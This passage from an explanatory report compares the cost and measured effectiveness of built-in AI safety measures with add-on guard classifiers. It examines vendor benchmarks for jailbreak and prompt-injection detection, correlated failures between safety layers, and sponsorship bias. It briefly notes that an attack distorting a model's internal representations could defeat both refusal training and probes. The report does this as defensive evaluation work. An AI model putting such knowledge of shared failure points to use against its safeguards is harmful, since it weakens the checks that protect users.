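The two accounts differ on the share of messages that reach the language model, which matters most for the running cost. According to the blog post, the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave 8,000 a day for the language model. In the talk, the language model's share is "less than 10%", or up to 400,000 a day. QCon AI's *After It Works*, the announcement of a talk about DoorDash's newer moderation platform, also reports that about 90% of content avoids the expensive layers. The language-model bill could be up to 50 times higher with the first talk's figure than with the blog post's.

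DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity incidents fell by 50% after launch, but it had no control group. Its experience also can't settle whether native safety is cheaper, because the messages come from people rather than a base model that could be trained or probed, and the company gives no dollar amounts or staff hours. The case is good evidence only that a cascade of text classifiers needs regular work long after launch.

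### Sharing and switching

Other DoorDash teams soon wanted similar checks for profile pictures, reviews and fraud, so the company rebuilt SafeChat as a shared platform. An operator can likewise share an overlay among several language models. With a native design for three base models, the operator in the invented example would pay the extra $60,000 three times per release cycle, and each model would need to handle 4.1 billion tokens a day to justify it. A native design therefore suits a company that serves one model at very high volume. At 100 billion tokens a day, that company would save $8,000 a day and recover the $60,000 in just over a week.

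A native design can also delay a switch to a new base model. Suppose the new model is 30% cheaper to run, but adapting the native system takes four weeks longer than testing the overlay. At 4.1 billion tokens a day, the delay costs about $34,000 in lost savings, on top of the extra $60,000 for the adaptation.

Overlays can also make an operator dependent on a vendor. If the vendor hosts the guard and keeps the labelled examples, the operator may have to start again when the price rises or the vendor changes its policy. An operator that keeps its own labelled text and test cases can more easily leave either kind of supplier. DoorDash's platform lets teams name a substitute for each model, and SafeChat switches to an outside vendor when the company's own servers fail.

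### Does independence have a value of its own?

Sellers of overlays argue that a separate guard is worth paying for even if a native system is equally accurate, because the two fail for different reasons. Khatri, who develops software for probes, agrees that a probe should never be the only safety control and expects operators to add a text classifier as an independent check. A fault that makes a probe read the wrong activations would leave a separate guard working. Refusal training and probes both depend on how the base model represents a request, so an attack that distorts this representation might defeat both.

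However, separate systems often fail together. PGuard and YuFeng-XGuard missed the same harmful items in Alibaba's test, although one is built-in and the other is an add-on. The way the systems are arranged can also cancel out the benefit of having both. At DoorDash, the classifier had already passed messages with abbreviations as safe, so it made no difference whether the language model understood them.

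The size of the benefit depends on how closely the errors are related. If two systems miss shares a and b of harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ √[a(1 − a) b(1 − b)].

In the earlier example, refusal training missed 20% of harmful requests and a guard missed 10%. Only 2% got past both because the errors were unrelated. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, 8% would get past both. For every 1,000 harmful requests, adding the guard prevents 180 harmful answers if the errors are unrelated, but 120 if they have that correlation.

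In the invented example, a million 1,000-token requests would cost $1,000 to serve, and the overlay would add $100. If 1,000 of the requests are harmful, each additional harmful answer prevented costs 56 cents with unrelated errors and 83 cents with correlated ones. Either price is trivial for stopping an answer that would have helped someone make a weapon, but may be too high when the worst outcome is a rude message.

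The comparison should therefore include the benefit as a measured result. A test that runs both systems together already includes it, so giving the overlay extra credit for being separate would count it twice. Such a test misses rare breakdowns, like a faulty software update. The operator can check the effect of a breakdown by disabling each component in turn and counting how many harmful answers the other one still stops.

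## Do sellers' and developers' own studies overstate savings?

The company that builds a safety system usually also measures how much it saves. Anthropic measured its own 40-fold cut in cost, and Alibaba produced the figure that a separate guard costs 2.7 times as much. Such figures can mislead even when accurate, because the developer chooses the rival, the settings and the workload. One much-advertised model of 2026 was 445 times cheaper than its competitors in its maker's test, but only 6 to 26 times cheaper when outsiders compared it with small, cheap models.

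### How favourable choices add up

The effects of these choices multiply, even though each may look harmless. Suppose the best rival costs three times as much to run as a new guard. If last year's rival costs twice as much as this year's, comparing the new guard with last year's gives a factor of six. If batching halves the new guard's cost and the developer doesn't batch the old one, the factor rises to 12. Testing on a workload where the new guard's cost advantage is 1.5 times its usual size raises the factor to 18.

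The workload alone can change a saving several-fold. LiteLLM makes software that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to handle it. LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* compares the cost with sending everything to Claude Opus 5, an expensive model:

| Workload | Saving | Quality relative to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| RouterArena | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| Simulation on DevGPT conversations | 65.4% | not measured |
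| Simulation on WildChat conversations | 64.9% | not measured |
| Six public benchmarks | 40.4% | 97.1% |
| WildChat conversations about code | 20.0% | not measured |

The heading over these results, "40% to 75% cheaper", is accurate because it names the two workloads it covers, but a company whose users mostly write code should expect savings closer to 20%. The biggest saving also came with the lower of the two quality scores. A customer who already uses a mid-priced model for everything would save less than any of these figures.

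Testing many versions and reporting the best one also inflates the score. If six versions of a guard are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of the six will score about 1.3 points too high on average. Leaving poor results unpublished has the same effect, but readers can't count the attempts.

### Fiddler against Amazon and Microsoft

Fiddler sells guard models, which are overlays. In April 2025 it tested them against Amazon Bedrock's guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and two systems it classed as language-model judges. Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) reports these results for detecting jailbreaks, where a text unit is 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens:

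| | Best F1 | Delay | Price per 1,000 text units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | 0.94 | 105 ms | $0.021 |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 260 ms | $0.15 |
| Microsoft | 0.87 | 165 ms | $0.38 |

Fiddler designed parts of its test carefully. It used public test sets, excluded examples from its own training data, and called each service from nearby so that network distance would not slow the responses. It also compared itself with products that customers were buying. But it left out open guard models such as Llama Guard, which a customer could run on its own chips, so the test can't show that Fiddler was the cheapest option.

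The accuracy comparison also favours Fiddler, though less obviously. Fiddler's models output a continuous score, which allows hundreds of possible thresholds, while Amazon's and Microsoft's services offer only three settings (low, medium and high). "Best F1" normally means the F1 at whichever threshold gives the highest value. Finer control is a real advantage for a customer, but choosing the threshold on the test data exaggerates it. Amazon's deficit on jailbreaks is only 0.02, which this exaggeration could explain.

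Some of the advertised multiples don't match the results in the same document:

| Fiddler's claimed advantage | Advertised | Calculated from its results |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against Amazon, toxicity | 2.5× | 2.2× |
| Speed against Microsoft, toxicity | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Price against Amazon, toxicity | 7× | 11× |
| Speed against Microsoft, faithfulness | 2.2× | 1.4× |

The toxicity multiples all fit the delay and price Fiddler lists for jailbreaks, so somebody probably copied a number into the wrong row. One of these errors makes Fiddler look worse, which suggests carelessness rather than bias. Still, a competitor checking the document would have found the errors in minutes.

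The prices are a poor measure of compute, because they include each company's profit margin. They also leave out platform fees, networking and integration, as Fiddler acknowledges. The difference in a customer's total bill is much smaller than sevenfold. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $3 per million tokens, reading 1,000 text units costs $0.75 without a jailbreak check. Amazon's check raises that to $0.90 and Fiddler's raises it to $0.77, so choosing Fiddler's saves 14% before counting the cost of the answers.

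Fiddler has since advertised its guardrails as "the industry's fastest", at under 80 milliseconds. A test against a handful of products can't show that one is the fastest in the industry. In the *REALGUARD* tests, several open guards took between 27 and 59 milliseconds per query, though they ran on a local chip with no network delay.

Unequal thresholds distort another seller's ranking far more. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, which appears to come from the security company GuardionAI, puts that company's guard first:

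| Guard | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI | 86.3% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Microsoft | 43.0% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Google | 18.7% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Amazon | 10.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

At these settings, GuardionAI's guard would block 163,000 of every million harmless requests and Amazon's would block 3,000. More than half of the test cases seem to be attacks, so false alarms barely lower the F1 score. Extra false alarms explain only part of GuardionAI's lead. If Microsoft's guard flagged additional requests at random until its false positive rate reached 16.3%, its recall would rise to only about 38%. But hardly any operator would accept that many false alarms, and the results don't show how much GuardionAI's guard would catch at Amazon's false positive rate of 0.3%. The ranking also places products from Lakera and ProtectAI fifth and sixth without giving their scores.

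### Jev and the 445-fold saving

Jev is a *decision model*. It reads a text and some questions with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. TypeSafe AI launched it in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the founder's launch post, lists guardrails and jailbreak detection among Jev's suggested uses. In that role, Jev would be an overlay.

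TypeSafe AI advertises Jev as "193.6x Faster, 444.6x Cheaper", based on its own tests of decision tasks. *TypeSafe AI Jev* (Neely, 2026) gives the launch claims as 20 to 200 times faster and 40 to 400 times cheaper, so the advertised speed is near the top of its range and the advertised saving is above its range. According to *Jev and LLMs* (Ibryam, 2026), TypeSafe regards the advertised figures as the high end of what it expects in practice. A demonstration on the same web page was 75 times faster and 171 times cheaper than ordinary language models, taking 0.114 seconds compared with 8.566 and costing $0.000081 compared with $0.013880.

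The advantage shrinks further against small models:

| Tester | Compared with | Jev's speed advantage | Jev's price advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeSafe, headline | Language models on its own tasks | 194× | 445× |
| TypeSafe, demonstration | Language models | 75× | 171× |
| LiteLLM | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.4× | 26× |
| Benchmark Heaven | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not given | 15× |
| Benchmark Heaven | GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | not given | 6× |

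LiteLLM had each model sort the same 80 invented requests three times. Jev matched the expected label 95% of the time and Haiku 74%. However, LiteLLM wrote the labels itself, nobody reviewed them independently, and it did not try other prompts, which might have helped Haiku. LiteLLM lists all of these limits beside its results and warns that the results don't establish performance under load.

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), a public test of 534 decisions, ranks Jev first of 21 systems and GPT-5.6 Luna eleventh. The ranking gives equal weight to intelligence, calibration (whether the stated probabilities are right), speed and cost. Luna scores higher than Jev on intelligence (97 to 90) and calibration (90 to 83). An operator that cares mainly about catching harm might therefore prefer Luna, even though it costs 24 cents per 1,000 decisions and Jev costs 4.

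Judging by LiteLLM's figures, most of the 26-fold cost gap between Jev and Haiku comes from the price of reading a token, rather than from Jev writing nothing. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so its 240 calls contained about 765 tokens each. If the same text came to roughly as many tokens for Haiku, reading it at $1 per million accounts for over 90% of what Haiku's calls cost. Jev's lower price may reflect a smaller or more efficient model, or TypeSafe, which has new funding, may be trying to win customers. Almeida admits that TypeSafe can't prove its pricing isn't subsidised.

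InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090* (2026) isolates the time saved by not writing out answers. It ran the same 27-billion-parameter open model on a single home graphics card in two ways, choosing from fixed answers and writing them out. Choosing was 1.3 times as fast when the written answer had four tokens and 5.5 times as fast when it had fifty. The two methods got 21 and 23 of 47 questions right. These timings imply about 0.3 seconds to read the prompt and 0.026 seconds to write each token, so a 194-fold advantage from skipping the writing alone would require comparison with a model that writes more than 2,000 tokens per decision. A large reasoning model might write that much, but a yes-or-no question doesn't require one. Goedecke points out in *Jev means structured output is interesting again* (2026) that ordinary language models can already restrict their answers to a fixed format, and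 such a model is the fairer comparison.

Equal accuracy is also uncertain. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, notes that TypeSafe's tests measure how often Jev agrees with the average of two leading models, not how often it is right. If those models are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and Jev agrees with them on 90%, Jev's own accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The claim of "zero hallucinations" means only that Jev always returns one of the permitted answers, which may still be wrong. Neely objects that TypeSafe made this claim true by narrowing the task. The narrowing also removes any written reasoning, which some regulated customers need.

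Jev can still be useful. For 32 cents, paddo used it to check 9,081 doubtful product matches, a job that had gone undone because a frontier model would have been too expensive. When paddo checked 50 of the verdicts by hand, they agreed with 48. But Jev also abstained on 2,686 pairs, and having a person review those at even ten cents each would cost over 800 times as much as the model.

A cheap overlay like Jev matters to a safety buyer mostly because it changes the baseline for measuring savings. Jev would charge 0.084 cents to read the average exchange in Anthropic's 2025 sample, an overhead of about 1.2%, compared with 23.8% for the Haiku guards. A native system that is far cheaper than a Haiku guard might save almost nothing compared with Jev. This assumes Jev could catch the same attacks, which would need a separate test.

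### Red Hat and later comparisons

Cyril and two colleagues at the software company Red Hat compared Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and delay in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (October 2, 2026). This comparison is more relevant than TypeSafe's, since an operator choosing a guardrail would rarely consider a frontier model that takes many seconds to respond. A 200-fold gain in speed is also unlikely here, because Jev takes 70 to 500 milliseconds per response, by TypeSafe's account, and many conventional guards take less than that.

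Red Hat has an interest too, because it sells a platform on which customers run AI models and guardrails themselves, whereas TypeSafe hosts Jev. The article presents the choice as one between the flexibility of language-model judges and the reliability and portability of traditional guardrails. Portability is worth valuing, but it is also a selling point of Red Hat's platform. Buyers should treat the test as evidence from a competitor, useful for finding weaknesses in Jev that TypeSafe had no reason to look for.

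The comparison with large language models went out of date within weeks. About ten companies launched something similar, according to *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026), which tested eight decision models. The leading models were close on accuracy but differed in cost, delay and how much rewording a question changed their answers. Bennett works for Arize, whose evaluation product can use Jev as a judge, so Bennett isn't disinterested either.

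In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha and Hamel Husain (2026) tuned the threshold of each of six decision models before comparing how well they found errors in 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent. Three of the models, not including Jev, could reach 80% precision and 80% recall at the same threshold. With the default threshold of 0.5, some models did much worse than they could have. A seller who tunes its own model's threshold and leaves a rival's at the default can therefore create an accuracy gap without changing either model.

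### Artificial Analysis and Nvidia

The companies willing to fund independent testers are often the ones whose products are being tested. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis compared open guard models in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* discloses the partnership at the top and describes the analysis as independent.

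Each guard classified 7,232 prompts from three public test sets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The firm measured delay separately on 450 prompts, 150 from each set, sending one request at a time after 20 warm-up requests. It disclosed more than most sellers do, publishing the full text of the instructions it gave the guards so that anyone with the same models can repeat the accuracy test.

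Several design choices still affect the ranking, though none clearly points to Nvidia's influence:

- The headline score averages the F1 of the three sets equally. A prompt in XSTest therefore carries roughly 11 times the weight of one in ToxicChat, the set that consists of real user messages.
- Nvidia had four model families in the test, some with several settings, and most other developers had one or two entries. More entries give a company a better chance that one of them comes out on top by luck.
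- Guards that expect the operator to supply a policy received one that Artificial Analysis had written. For Google's ShieldGemma, that policy was broader than the four categories the model advertises.
- The firm timed OpenAI's moderation service over the internet and all the other guards on the machine that ran them.

The test covers prompts but not responses, reports no costs and includes no native systems. Because the firm sent one request at a time, the results don't show throughput either. Artificial Analysis says the work is not a full benchmark and that future tests should report cost and throughput, among other things. The results can help a buyer choose between guards, but they don't show whether overlays cost more or less than native safety.

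### Evidence from other fields

Nobody seems to have measured how much sponsorship or weak baselines inflate savings in AI safety. Other fields have better data.

The closest parallel is in physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to speed up fluid simulations. They checked whether each paper compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the conventional method was efficient. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers were not publishing negative results.

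This carries over well, because a claim that a probe is 40 times cheaper than a guard has the same form as a claim that a neural network is 40 times faster than a conventional solver. Most of the physicists had no product to sell, so researchers can neglect the baseline without a commercial motive. An academic paper on probes therefore needs the same check as a company's. The 79% figure doesn't carry over, because fluid simulation has decades of refined conventional methods that a newcomer can easily overlook, while guard models are only a few years old.

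The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, which is consistent with bias in the choice of question, dose or comparison treatment before any data are collected.

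Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Similar pairs of drugs produced opposite winners depending on who paid for the trial, which is why the paper is called *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The researchers pointed to choices such as giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose. A seller comparing AI safety systems could similarly set a rival guard's threshold at an unsuitable level.

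The medical figures measure how often the sponsor wins, not by how much, so we can't use them to decide whether to divide a claimed 40-fold saving by two or by ten. AI companies also face weaker controls than drug companies, which have to register many trials in advance and submit data to regulators. But a buyer can rerun a software test in a day if the models are available, which isn't possible with a drug trial.

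### Developers' access

Developers can reasonably reply that only they can run some of these studies. For example, only Anthropic can measure how often its system refuses real Claude traffic, or train a probe on Claude's activations. If buyers ignored every study by an interested party, they would have almost no evidence about built-in safety in the largest commercial models.

The reply is stronger for a developer's measurements of its own system than for its measurements of rivals, because the developer has no special access to a rival's guard and no reason to run it well. Readers can therefore provisionally accept a carefully measured overhead for a built-in system and look elsewhere for the overhead of the best add-on. The reply hardly applies to open models such as Llama and Qwen, since outsiders can read their activations as easily as the developers can.

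Outsiders could check a developer's results without seeing its private traffic. The developer could run an outsider's test program on its own servers and release only the totals, such as the number of requests flagged and the chip time used. The outsider would still have to trust that the developer chose a typical sample.

### Remedies and their limits

In a preregistered test, both sides agree on the rival systems, workload, false positive rate and main measure, and publish a dated plan before anyone runs the test. This prevents a developer from picking the best of five workloads after seeing the results. The developer could still try all five privately and register the best one, so the test should use data that neither side has seen. The plan also needs a rule for software updates, because a serving program may change between registration and testing.

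*Each side tunes its own system.* Fiddler could have invited Amazon and Microsoft to choose the settings for their own services. This removes the most common excuse for a poor result, but a rival with little to gain may decline, and a large company can spend far more on tuning than a small one. A fixed limit on time and chips helps reduce that advantage. To keep thresholds from fitting the test set, Saha suggests splitting the labelled data into five parts, choosing the threshold on four and measuring on the fifth, then repeating this for each part.

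Someone still has to pay an independent tester. A fund that native and overlay developers both contribute to would be better than a single sponsor, and the contract should let the tester publish whatever it finds. In the MLPerf benchmarks, entrants review one another's submissions, and one division requires everyone to run the same model. But companies choose what to enter, so they may leave out systems that would do badly.

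Publishing the configurations, scripts and logs lets outsiders find mistakes without repeating the whole study. LiteLLM offers its evidence and scripts for download, and Benchmark Heaven publishes its test program and public tasks. Hosted services can change without notice, so an exact rerun may be impossible after a few months. Published test cases also tend to end up in training data, so some test cases have to stay secret.

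Disclosing funding is the easiest remedy but the least effective. Readers learn that a result may be biased, but not how much each choice in the study's design changed it or in which direction. Readers of Artificial Analysis's benchmark learn more from the published prompts than from the disclosure about Nvidia.

### Legal limits on comparative claims

The Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy on substantiation requires US advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as a test, the company must have at least that level. In 2025 the commission applied these principles in acting against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. The commission alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the company had built the tool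 mainly for academic writing. A safety guard has the same problem if its excellent results come from a workload its customers don't have.

The European Union has more specific rules for advertisements that identify a competitor. Directive 2006/114/EC allows them if they are not misleading, compare products that meet the same needs, and objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". National courts and authorities can require the advertiser to produce evidence. TypeSafe's claim that Jev's input price is 238 times lower than Claude Fable 5.1's is easy to verify, but it is debatable whether a decision model and a general language model meet the same needs. A 40-fold figure from an unusual workload might not count as "representative".

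Advertising laws are a weak safeguard against overstated savings. They usually don't cover a research paper until the company uses it to sell something. Regulators bring few cases, and a claim like "up to 40 times cheaper, based on internal tests" may be lawful even if most buyers would save far less.

Some software licences also keep independent tests from appearing by forbidding customers to publish benchmarks without the vendor's permission. Programmers call these bans DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests, published in the early 1980s, displeased Oracle. In 2003 a New York court barred the security company Network Associates from using such a clause after the company had objected to a magazine's comparison of firewalls, but the clauses remain common in business software. The AWS service terms, by contrast, have allowed customers to publish benchmarks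 if they disclose everything needed to repeat them and let AWS test their products in return. A buyer who plans to compare guardrails can check for a ban before signing and ask the vendor to replace it with terms like those of AWS.
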